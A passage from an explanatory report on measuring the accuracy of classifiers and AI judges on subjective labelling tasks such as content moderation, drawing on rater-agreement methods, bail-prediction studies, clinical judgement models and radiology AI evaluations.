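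Resnick and colleagues think it is rare for a task to have an objective answer and equally bad mistakes but no true labels, because objective answers usually come to light eventually (though perhaps only for an unrepresentative subset, such as the borrowers whom a lender accepted). A platform that believes its policy settles every case could still be in this position. Their simulations show how misleading human labels can be there. In one, raters recognise 80% of true positives and 70% of true negatives, and a classifier that is right on 99% of items scores 74% against single raters and 88% against panels of five. Larger panels usually help here, but not always. In another constructed case, scoring against a panel of three puts two classifiers in the wrong order, although scoring against a single rater puts them in the right order. The classifiers' scores against the panel differ by less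 than 0.2 percentage points, so the case doesn't show that such reversals matter much in practice.

### The highest score a model could reach

A model that matches every majority in the ten-comment example scores 71% against individuals:

(6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 71%.

A model that gives one answer per comment can do no better than choose the more popular answer each time. Its ceiling is therefore the average, across comments, of the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of people who give one of the two answers. Requiring 80% agreement before deployment would rule out every possible model here, and every person too. Two people drawn at random from this pool agree on 66.5% of the comments, so Model B, at 65%, predicts a stranger's opinion nearly as well as another person does.

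A high ceiling doesn't show that a model has done a hard task well. A program that removed all ten comments without reading them would score 71%, so a simple baseline belongs next to the ceiling. The gap between majority and individual scoring can also be large on real data. On a toxicity task, Gordon and colleagues found that ROC AUC fell from 0.95 with majority scoring to 0.73 with individual scoring.

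Estimating the ceiling takes many raters per item. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the average share of raters who chose the more popular label in three datasets: 0.76 for sarcasm, 0.75 for sentiment and 0.83 for offensiveness, with three to six raters per text. These figures overestimate the ceiling, because a few raters will lean one way by chance. If every rater tossed a coin, the true ceiling would be 0.5, but the average share would be 0.75 with three raters and 0.69 with four or five. The raters in these datasets were presumably not guessing, but a ceiling calculated from so few of them is still unreliable.

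Lu and colleagues also want a model to express how divided people are. They ask it for a label and a confidence, and compare these with the actual split among raters. With two labels, their error measure is the difference between the probability the model gives a label and the share of raters who chose it. If a model is 95% confident that a comment should be removed and 55% of raters agree, its error is 0.40.

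That measure needs several raters for each text. With only one label per text, a model minimises its average absolute distance by giving the more popular answer a probability of 1. Cross-entropy avoids this problem by penalising the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's label. If 55% of raters would answer yes for a comment, a model that predicts 0.55 has an average penalty of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while one that predicts 0.95 has an average penalty of 1.38. The model therefore scores best by predicting the true share of raters who would answer yes, even though each label is only a yes or a no.

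### How many people is a model worth?

A cross-entropy of 0.69 means little to most managers. Resnick and colleagues translate such scores into rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgement would score as well as the classifier.

The researchers hold back one rater's label on each item as the target. They form a benchmark panel from some of the remaining raters and use a rule to turn the panel's labels into a prediction of the target. They repeat this for panels of one, two, three and more people, using many random divisions of the raters. They then plot the predictions' average score against panel size and call the result a power curve. The classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the classifier's score against the same targets.

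A bad rule for combining the panel's labels makes people look worse, and so makes the classifier look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues use a rule that bases its predictions on the votes on other items. If two votes to remove and one to keep were followed by another vote to remove 90% of the time on those items, the rule predicts a 0.9 probability that the next rater will vote to remove. They prove that, with enough data, no other rule that ignores the raters' identities does better on cross-entropy.

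They illustrate the method with three older systems, which say little about what current models can do:

- An early classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia had a rater equivalence of 7.63 after calibration. This corresponds to asking eight people about 63% of the comments and seven about the rest. Before calibration it was 4.24, so adjusting the probabilities alone nearly doubled the figure. The margin of error is wide because the power curve is almost flat at that point.
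- A classifier of news credibility managed 0.48. Someone could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and, for the others, quoting the overall rate at which raters had called events "certainly accurate", 79.7%.
- Reddit's net upvotes, used to predict which of two images a person would prefer, were worth 2.39 people, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

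In the Reddit case, a bad combining rule made the same upvotes appear to be worth 11.41 people. The rule reports the panel's vote share, so after a single vote it predicts the next one with complete certainty. Cross-entropy then gives it a severe penalty whenever the next person disagrees.

A rater equivalence of 7.63 measures only how well the classifier predicts another person's label on comments like those in the test. It doesn't mean that a community can dismiss seven moderators, because moderators may notice a new kind of abuse, and users may change how they write once they know what the classifier catches.

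### Looking for a hidden true label

A much older tradition starts from the assumption that each item does have one true label and that raters make mistakes about it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patients' records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to moderation, the procedure runs as follows:

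1. Start with a guess at the probability that each comment is a true violation, such as the share of raters who called it one.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts. Use them to estimate how common violations are, and how often each rater gives each label to true violations and to acceptable comments. The table of these rates for one rater is called a confusion matrix.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability for each comment with Bayes' rule.
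4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose that at some point the estimates say that 30% of comments are violations. Ana flags 90% of violations and 10% of acceptable comments, while Ben and Carla each flag 60% of violations and 30% of acceptable comments. Ana flags a comment, and Ben and Carla pass it. The odds that it is a violation are

(0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.7) × (0.4/0.7) = 1.26,

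or a probability of 56%. The procedure sides with Ana against the majority, because she has been more reliable. In the next round, this comment counts as 0.56 of a violation when the procedure re-estimates all three people's error rates.

The method is still used, including with AI labellers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to combine labels from two language models, starting from 400 human annotations.

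Its assumptions are strict. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets them out, each rater behaves in the same way throughout, the raters' errors are independent once we know the true label, and a rater's answer depends on the item only through that label. The last assumption implies that all violations are equally easy to spot. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, relaxes it by making the chance of a correct label

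1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)).

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a comment with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1. GLAD can therefore attribute a split vote to a hard comment instead of a bad rater, although it still assumes that the comment has a single true label.

Independence is the bigger problem for judgement tasks, because people who share an outlook disagree with others on the same comments. For example, five raters might judge 100 comments. All five would remove 20 and keep 50. On the other 30, two strict raters vote to remove and three lenient ones vote to keep. Starting from the vote shares, the Dawid–Skene procedure ends up treating the lenient view as the truth. It estimates that the strict raters wrongly flag 37.5% of acceptable comments (30 out of 80) and that each disputed comment has a nearly 100% chance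 of being acceptable. These estimates are useful if a policy settles the disputed comments and the lenient raters have read it correctly. Otherwise, the procedure has turned a difference in standards into an error rate and a 3–2 split into near certainty. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which has happened.

Even when a true label exists and the raters' error rates are known, we may not be able to work out a model's true accuracy. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right on 90% of items and a classifier matches 90% of the labels. Out of 1,000 items, the human labels are wrong on 100. The classifier might be perfect and disagree with the labels on exactly those 100. Or it might repeat all 100 human mistakes and make 100 of its own on other items, in which case it would match 100 + 800 = 900 labels but have a true accuracy of only 80%. To tell these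 cases apart, we need to know whether the classifier and the people tend to make the same mistakes. A classifier trained on human labels may well have learned some of the raters' mistakes, so a developer shouldn't assume that its errors are unrelated to theirs.

### One shared truth or several readings?

Could a developer find out from the labels themselves whether people are missing a common target or aiming at different ones? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a test. In their model, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t depends on several ingredients:

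label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ).

Here μⱼ is the population's shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is the rater's own stable departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the rater's general tendencies (ρ) and passing influences such as tiredness (σ). If δ is zero for everyone, there is one global truth. If δ is large, each rater has their own truth and can still express it incorrectly.

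In this test, raters judge one another's labels. The test then measures how much the chance that a label is accepted varies across items, labellers, judges, and labeller-judge pairs. If some items confuse everybody and the raters are otherwise alike, most of the variation will be between items, which suggests a single truth. If acceptance depends mainly on who is judging whom, the raters probably have different but coherent readings.

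Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 items from a language task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled the items and explained their labels in writing. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. In a typical case, a judge had about a 90% chance of accepting a label. The estimated variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between the people who had given the labels.

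Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but a mixture of the two situations, which they expect to be common, seems the safer reading of their numbers. They say the clearest sign of individual truths is that variation between labellers and between pairs far exceeds variation between items. Here both are much smaller than the variation between items. The large variation between judges comes from only four people, and it could mean that some people are harder to satisfy, not that they read the sentences differently.

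They found a more persuasive sign of individual readings when they compared two definitions of error: departing from the consensus and rejecting one's own earlier answer. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, partly because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns. The odds that annotators rejected their own earlier answers were about a third lower on those items. They stood by answers that others disputed, which people who had guessed would not normally do. Chew and colleagues caution that even stable patterns of agreement between annotators could come from a shared shortcut or from differences in expertise.

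A moderation team could run a similar test by having its members review one another's decisions and reasons with the names removed. The team would learn more from this than from collecting more single votes, because votes alone don't show whether a rater is careless or just strict, like those in the five-rater example.

### When one person accepts two answers

So far, each rater has had one opinion per item, but a rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers, perhaps because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study its effect on large language models (LLMs) that judge other models' outputs. Developers normally make everyone choose a single answer and check the judge by comparing its ratings with human ones.

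Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose 50% of raters consider a comment toxic, 20% consider it not toxic, and 30% accept either answer and pick at random. Then 65% will answer "toxic". In a second group, 65% consider the comment toxic and 35% don't. The recorded answers are identical, but 80% of the first group would accept the label "toxic", compared with only 65% of the second. A platform that filters comments when at least 75% would accept that label should filter this one for the first group and leave it up for the second.

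Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal raters' underlying opinions unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right, such as choosing a "maybe" option provided for that purpose. The problem also affects scoring against individual raters. Averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of the model's agreement with the answers they chose, but they might also have accepted other answers.

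People and LLMs may break ties differently. An LLM could agree with a rater that two answers are both reasonable but always pick the one the rater didn't, and an agreement score would count each case as a failure. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, the usual checks based on forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by checks that allowed several answers. In an earlier version with eight LLMs, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity when several answers were allowed but ranked seventh on forced choices.

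But Guerdan and colleagues had no data on which answers people would have accepted. They had ordinary forced-choice labels, and simulated the missing data by varying the chance that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When that chance was below about 20–30%, the best of the forced-choice measures, which compares the whole distribution of answers, did almost as well as their own measure. So their results show how badly the usual check can fail if people often accept both answers, but they don't show how often people accept both.

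The remedies take little enough work that developers can try them before that question is settled. They can add a clearly defined "maybe", or ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Should everybody's view count equally?

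Subjective utility is an average over people, an approach Resnick and colleagues take from Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle. The average gives each person's agreement the same weight, however much the decision matters to them.

Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 20% of a site's users, and 90% of the group and 40% of everyone else would remove it. Overall support for removal is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50%, so a model scored on the share of users who agree with it gets the same score whether it removes the comment or keeps it. If it keeps the comment, it agrees with 60% of the other users but only 10% of the people insulted. Counting the views of the people insulted twice would raise support for removal to 57%. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from a scoring formula.

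Resnick and colleagues recommend calculating separate scores for groups that might differ, which at least shows the gap between 60% and 10%. They also stress that the raters must represent the people whose opinions matter. They cite earlier work in which algorithms did well against labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but worse against labels from other communities.

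One of the two possible mistakes may also do more harm than the other. Suppose removing a comment harms each person who wanted it kept three times as much as keeping it harms each person who wanted it removed. Removal is then justified only if more than 75% of people want it, so the six comments at 55% should stay up, and Model B gets all ten decisions right. The framework can account for this difference in harm with another scoring function, but plain agreement weights both mistakes equally.

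### Does it matter who the raters are?

The urn model also treats raters as interchangeable, but real raters often aren't. The differences between Chew and colleagues' four judges suggest this, although Koshy and colleagues found mixed evidence.

The proof that individual scoring is unbiased still holds in this case, provided that the raters are a random sample of the relevant population, but the estimate may be imprecise. Suppose half of a population would remove every comment and the other half would keep every comment. A model that always removes comments has a true agreement score of 50%. If one randomly chosen person labels the entire test set, the model will score either 100% or 0%. The estimate is unbiased because those possibilities average out to 50%, but a developer who runs the test once will be badly misled. A developer who calculates the score one rater at a time therefore still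 needs many different raters.

Rater equivalence is more fragile because the rule that combines the benchmark panel's labels ignores who gave them. If Ana predicts other people's opinions better than Ben does, a rule that used this information could make more accurate predictions from the same panel. Ignoring it may therefore understate the panel's accuracy and overstate how many people the classifier is equivalent to.

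Predicting each person's vote separately also raises the maximum possible score. In the ten-comment example, a model that gives one answer per comment can score at most 71%. A model that knows who is going to decide could in principle score 100%, if each person applies a consistent standard. The 71% limit therefore applies to a filter that must treat a comment the same way for everybody, but not to Venire's forecasts for individual moderators.

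## Studies of tasks where the outcome can be observed

A model that forecasts a moderator's vote can at best match the vote. When a task has an observable outcome, a model can do better than the people it might replace, and researchers can measure by how much. Bail decisions are a well-known example.

### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied about 758,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would fail to appear in court. The courts record every failure to appear, so the researchers had a clear outcome to predict.

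"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (Kleinberg et al., 2018) describes a model that predicts whether defendants released before trial will fail to appear in court. The model learned from the charges, criminal records and ages of defendants whom judges had released. Judges had released about half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have learned to release many of the same high-risk defendants.

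Comparing a model with the judges is difficult because, as *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, the court finds out whether a defendant returns only if a judge has released them, and released defendants are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same record on paper. The judges release 800, of whom 10% fail to appear, and jail the other 200 because of something they noticed in the courtroom. If 40% of those 200 would have failed to appear, releasing everybody would lead to 160 failures. A model trained on the released defendants would predict only 100, which would make the judges look needlessly strict.

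Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 150 fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000 and 120 fail to appear. The model then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 45 of those 100 had failed to appear, jailing them would leave 800 people released and 105 failures, 15 fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge had released all 900 people the model chose from.

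But this method can test only extra detentions. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a fuller simulation that also releases people whom the judges had jailed, so they depend on estimates of what those people would have done. The same difficulty arises outside bail decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. D'Amour describes newer statistical methods for this problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues tried in a criminal justice setting.

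If only one person has labelled a comment, a moderation team can ask nine more people to label it. A court cannot fill in its missing data this way, because nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

### Models that beat the people they copy

Psychologists began building formulas to copy experts' judgements because they often had no outcomes to train on. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates the danger to each caller but only occasionally learns what happened to them. The psychologist may have a sensible strategy but apply it inconsistently when tired or distracted. A formula that copied the strategy would always give the same answer to the same facts, so it might be more accurate than the psychologist.

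Goldberg tested this idea on a task with known answers. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients, whom seven hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to build these models, but he could later check both the models' and the psychologists' ratings against them.

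| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis | Does building it require diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | No |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 | No |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | No |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 | Only to find out who it is |
| Best weighted sum for predicting the diagnosis | 0.46 | Yes |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, though. Averaging all the psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than copying one psychologist did, and learning directly from the diagnoses improved it most.

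Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to explain when a copy wins:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ.

Here Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well another weighted sum can predict the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C measures any insight the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't capture. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus 0.05 from insight, which makes 0.29 (Goldberg's figure of 0.28 differs slightly because these inputs are averages). The model is more accurate because applying the formula consistently adds 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 lost by leaving out the psychologist's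 insight.

Without the patients' diagnoses, Goldberg could have calculated only Rₛ, which measures how closely a psychologist's judgements followed a formula. Rₛ was unrelated to how accurately the psychologists told psychotic from neurotic patients.

Goldberg argued that if models beat people where the answers are known, we can reasonably assume they also do where the answers are unknown. That seems fair for the suicide prevention centre, because each caller has an outcome even if the psychologist never learns it. The argument doesn't apply to a moderator deciding whether "typical Marxist" is too rude, because that question has no outcome.

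*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) raised a further doubt about what such models capture. It reported that weights chosen at random, apart from having the right sign, did almost as well on Goldberg's task, with an average correlation of 0.30. The models may therefore have succeeded because they were consistent and identified which scores pointed towards psychosis, with little help from the psychologists' finer judgement. A model of an experienced moderator might be equally crude, and this would be hard to detect without an observed outcome.

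Goldberg's outcome was itself a kind of judgement, since clinicians had made the diagnoses and no laboratory test could confirm them. An independent diagnosis by somebody who knows more about the patient is still a useful check on a reading of questionnaire scores. However, Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which in this kind of research normally means that the clinicians diagnosed patients without relying on the test scores. The typical model beat the typical psychologist in two of those three samples and lost in the other.

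### When a hospital tests AI against its own doctors

Many medical AI tools are trained on doctors' opinions because better answers are expensive or slow to get. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month observational study of how managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital evaluated five such tools. The managers, who were trained radiologists, had chosen the tools partly for their excellent published results, such as a ROC AUC of 0.989 for the bone-age tool. All five disappointed them in the hospital's own tests.

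The paper's abstract describes expert labels as the ground truth for all five tools, but its detailed comparison shows that the developers of the two breast cancer tools used stronger evidence.

| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | An expert's outline, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two |
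| Finding urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |

The hospital tested the breast tools against radiologists' judgements, a weaker standard than the biopsy results used to train them. A tool trained on biopsies may be right when it disagrees with a radiologist about a mammogram. The managers came to recognise this problem, and one said of their usual standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Lebovitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the hospital's tests, so it is hard to tell how much the tools were at fault and how much the tests were.

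The bone-age tool comes closer to a judgement task. A doctor compares an X-ray of a child's hand with a medical atlas and finds the closest match. But doctors use different atlases and methods, and the same doctor may give a different answer on another day. The child's date of birth can't show which answer is right, because the test is meant to show whether the bones are ahead of the child's age or behind it. A tool that disagrees with the local radiologists may simply have learned a different convention.

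The hospital moved towards using the three tools supported only by experts' opinions, and was less sure about the two for breast cancer. This was sensible because the managers could compare the risks and benefits of using a tool without knowing exactly how accurate it was. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm. A moderation team could likewise let a model sort its queue before deciding whether to trust the model's verdicts.

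In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, rather than the arthritis grades that radiologists assign by looking for particular signs. Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of this gap, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades left out. A model trained to reproduce the grades would have been unlikely to learn this information.

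Pain is subjective, but it can serve as an outcome here because patients report it independently of the radiologist and have better access to it than anyone else. Their reports show that the grades are a poor guide to pain, which matters a great deal if doctors use the grades to decide who gets a knee replacement. The reports can't show that a radiologist misapplied the grading rules.

### Separating the risk from the decision

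If a model predicts an outcome, people with different values can use the same prediction. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, starts from a standard rule for such decisions. If acting needlessly costs c_FP and failing to act when necessary costs c_FN, the decision-maker should act when the probability of the event is at least

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

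Suppose a model estimates that a defendant has a 30% risk of failing to appear in court. A judge who thinks a failure to appear is four times as bad as jailing somebody needlessly would jail anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, including this defendant. Another judge, who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, has a threshold of 50% and would release the defendant. The judges can agree that the risk is 30% even though they disagree about what to do, and the courts can check the model's calibration on the defendants they release.

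Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that a difference in values doesn't explain. If a judge jails defendants with a 10% risk of misconduct and releases others with a 40% risk, no single threshold explains both decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. The estimate doesn't establish how many of the other judges predict well and apply their own thresholds.

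A developer could instead build the first judge's values into the model by making some errors count four times as much in training. In Gans' formula, a true risk q then produces the score

4q / (4q + (1 − q)),

so a risk of 30% becomes a score of 63%. The first judge can jail everyone who scores at least 50% and make the same decisions as before. The second judge would be misled by the score, unless somebody explained the weights so that the judge could work back to 30%.

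If a model is trained with weights that reflect values, recovering plain probabilities from its scores may be impossible in practice. Developers usually discourage a model from making extreme predictions, and this can interact with the weights so that the model gives nearly the same score to defendants with risks of 10% and 40%. No later choice of threshold can then separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training a model to predict plain probabilities and applying values afterwards is at least as good for every decision-maker as building the values in. These conditions can fail for some choices of weights. Building the values in can also be better if people find it hard to apply the right threshold.

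A moderator's "remove" label depends on both how the moderator reads a comment and their threshold for removal. Suppose half of a team would remove each of two comments. Everyone finds the first mildly rude, but only half the team tolerates mild rudeness. The second is either a joke or a vicious insult, and the team is evenly split on which. If the team now agrees to tolerate mild rudeness, the first comment should stay up, but the second is as disputed as before. A model trained on the old labels may have scored both comments 0.5, in which case no new threshold can separate them.

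The team could avoid some of this by recording its reasons separately from its decisions, for example by asking how rude a comment is and whether it is a joke. But two moderators may rate the same comment's rudeness differently, one giving it 6 out of 10 and the other 4. *Judging facts, judging norms* also warns against assuming that labels for the facts of a case are enough to train a model to make the judgement. Courts already use factual predictions about reoffending in bail decisions, but somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies jail.

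The same gap makes it hard to say whether moderators rely on a model too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance by how often people follow an AI's recommendation when it differs from their own first answer. It then separates the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

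Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, the AI is right on 60 of them, and a careful reader could tell which ones. Someone who follows the AI on 60 cases picked at random relies on it the right amount but gets only 52 cases right on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A moderation team can count how often its members follow a forecast, but it needs the true answers to calculate either of the losses that Guo and colleagues measure.

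### Could moderation have outcomes?

Removing a comment has consequences that a platform can observe. The commenter may break more rules or fewer, the discussion may calm down, and users may leave. Developers have good reason to want measures of these outcomes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

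*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) measured some of these consequences using 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's system acts on comments whose scores pass a threshold, so the study compared comments just above the threshold with comments just below it. The comments are nearly alike, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above. If the two groups of commenters later behave differently, the deletion is the likely cause. Comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would have been misleading, because the first group was probably ruder to begin with.

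In discussions of up to 20 comments, deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. This effect lasted longer than the drop in how much they commented, so it wasn't only because they commented less. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had little effect.

These results are good evidence that deleting comments near the threshold changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about obvious abuse, which scores far above it. They are also averages over many comments, whereas whether a released defendant comes to court bears directly on the forecast for that person. An author who behaves better after a deletion may not have broken the rules, since an undeserved punishment can also make people cautious.

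Another problem is that the researchers measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. If Facebook wrongly deleted every comment containing the word "Marxist", users who learned to avoid the word would have fewer comments deleted and would appear to follow the rules better. So would users who switched to insults that the system couldn't recognise. A platform could reduce the problem by having people review a sample of later comments without knowing the system's decisions, but those people would again be making judgements.

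Counting departures avoids that difficulty, since a user either comes back or doesn't. But somebody still has to decide whose departure matters. Suppose a stricter threshold drives away 30 users a month whose comments the site deletes, and keeps 20 who would otherwise have left because of insults. A site that wants as many users as possible should relax the threshold, but the moderators of r/ChangeMyView might be glad to see the 30 go. Counting departures can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the community is for.

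Choosing an outcome involves a value judgement in bail and medicine too. New York's legislature made failure to appear the relevant risk, and a model trained on re-arrests might rank defendants differently. Pierson and colleagues chose pain over the visible signs of arthritis because they cared about what patients suffer. Moderators could similarly ask the people a comment was aimed at how much it hurt them. The answers would be independent of the moderators' judgements, just as the patients' reports were independent of the radiologists' judgements. But they wouldn't show which comments should be removed, because fair criticism can hurt as much as an insult on a site where people come to have their opinions challenged.

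## Studies of how people label the same content

When raters disagree about a comment, some of the disagreement may come from mistakes such as misreadings. Penalizing a model for failing to predict a misreading would be unfair, so researchers have looked for ways to separate mistakes from settled opinions.

### Correcting for slips

Labelling projects often show raters the same item more than once to check that they are paying attention. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used these repeats to estimate how people's stable opinions divide. A person's stable opinion is the answer they would give most often if they labelled an item many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

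Their largest test used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not, and the data contained 100,696 repeat labels. The method runs as follows:

1. Sort the comments by the share of raters who called them toxic, and count how often people contradict themselves in each group. Where 55–60% of raters had said "toxic", people gave a different answer the second time in 29% of cases.
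2. Work out how often a single answer departs from the rater's stable opinion. If that chance is p, two answers differ when exactly one of them departs, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.29 gives a p of about 0.18.
3. Correct the vote. With two possible labels, the share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p). If six of ten raters said "toxic", the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36), or 66%.
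4. Draw at least ten labels for each comment at random from the corrected shares, and score the model's single decision against every one of them.

Step 3 widens the majority because random slips pull any vote towards an even split. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% and 28% and throws away the rest, which comes to nearly the same division.)

Gordon and colleagues then scored an oracle, an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. The oracle is perfect against majority labels by definition, but its score against individual opinions is much lower on some tasks than on others.

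| Task | Measure | Oracle, raw labels | Oracle, corrected for slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Jigsaw had reported toxicity models with a ROC AUC of 0.95. Gordon and colleagues trained a model with a popular design that scored 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individual opinions, the same as the oracle. The limit therefore comes from the labels rather than from any weakness in 2021 models, and a far more capable 2026 model would face the same limit if it gave everyone the same yes-or-no answer.

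A model that ranks comments could exceed the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73, because the oracle only outputs yes or no. Suppose 60% of people call one comment toxic and 90% call another toxic. The oracle labels both "toxic" and gets a ROC AUC of 0.5, while a model that scores them 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.70. The trained model also narrowly beat the oracle on recall, the share of people's "toxic" labels that a model also labels toxic, by 0.499 to 0.494.

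The figure also depends on how the researchers estimate slips. For datasets without repeats, they predicted each rater's labels from those of similar raters and treated the prediction errors as slips. On the Jigsaw comments, that method gives the oracle 0.81 instead of 0.73. The credibility result of 62.6% relies on the same method, so it may be too high. The researchers also checked the correction on 577 comments that somebody had labelled at least three times, where it closed only about a third of the gap between the oracle's raw ROC AUC and its ROC AUC against people's most frequent answers.

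More recent data suggest that moderation has no single ceiling. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) brings together 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. For hate speech, kappa ranged from 0.28 in an English dataset to 0.79 in Kinyarwanda. Raters agreed unanimously on 75% of the English posts despite the low kappa, because only about 9% of the posts were hateful and people find it easy to agree that an ordinary post is harmless. A developer who uses the ceiling from another dataset could badly misjudge the ceiling for their own.

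### Who calls more comments toxic?

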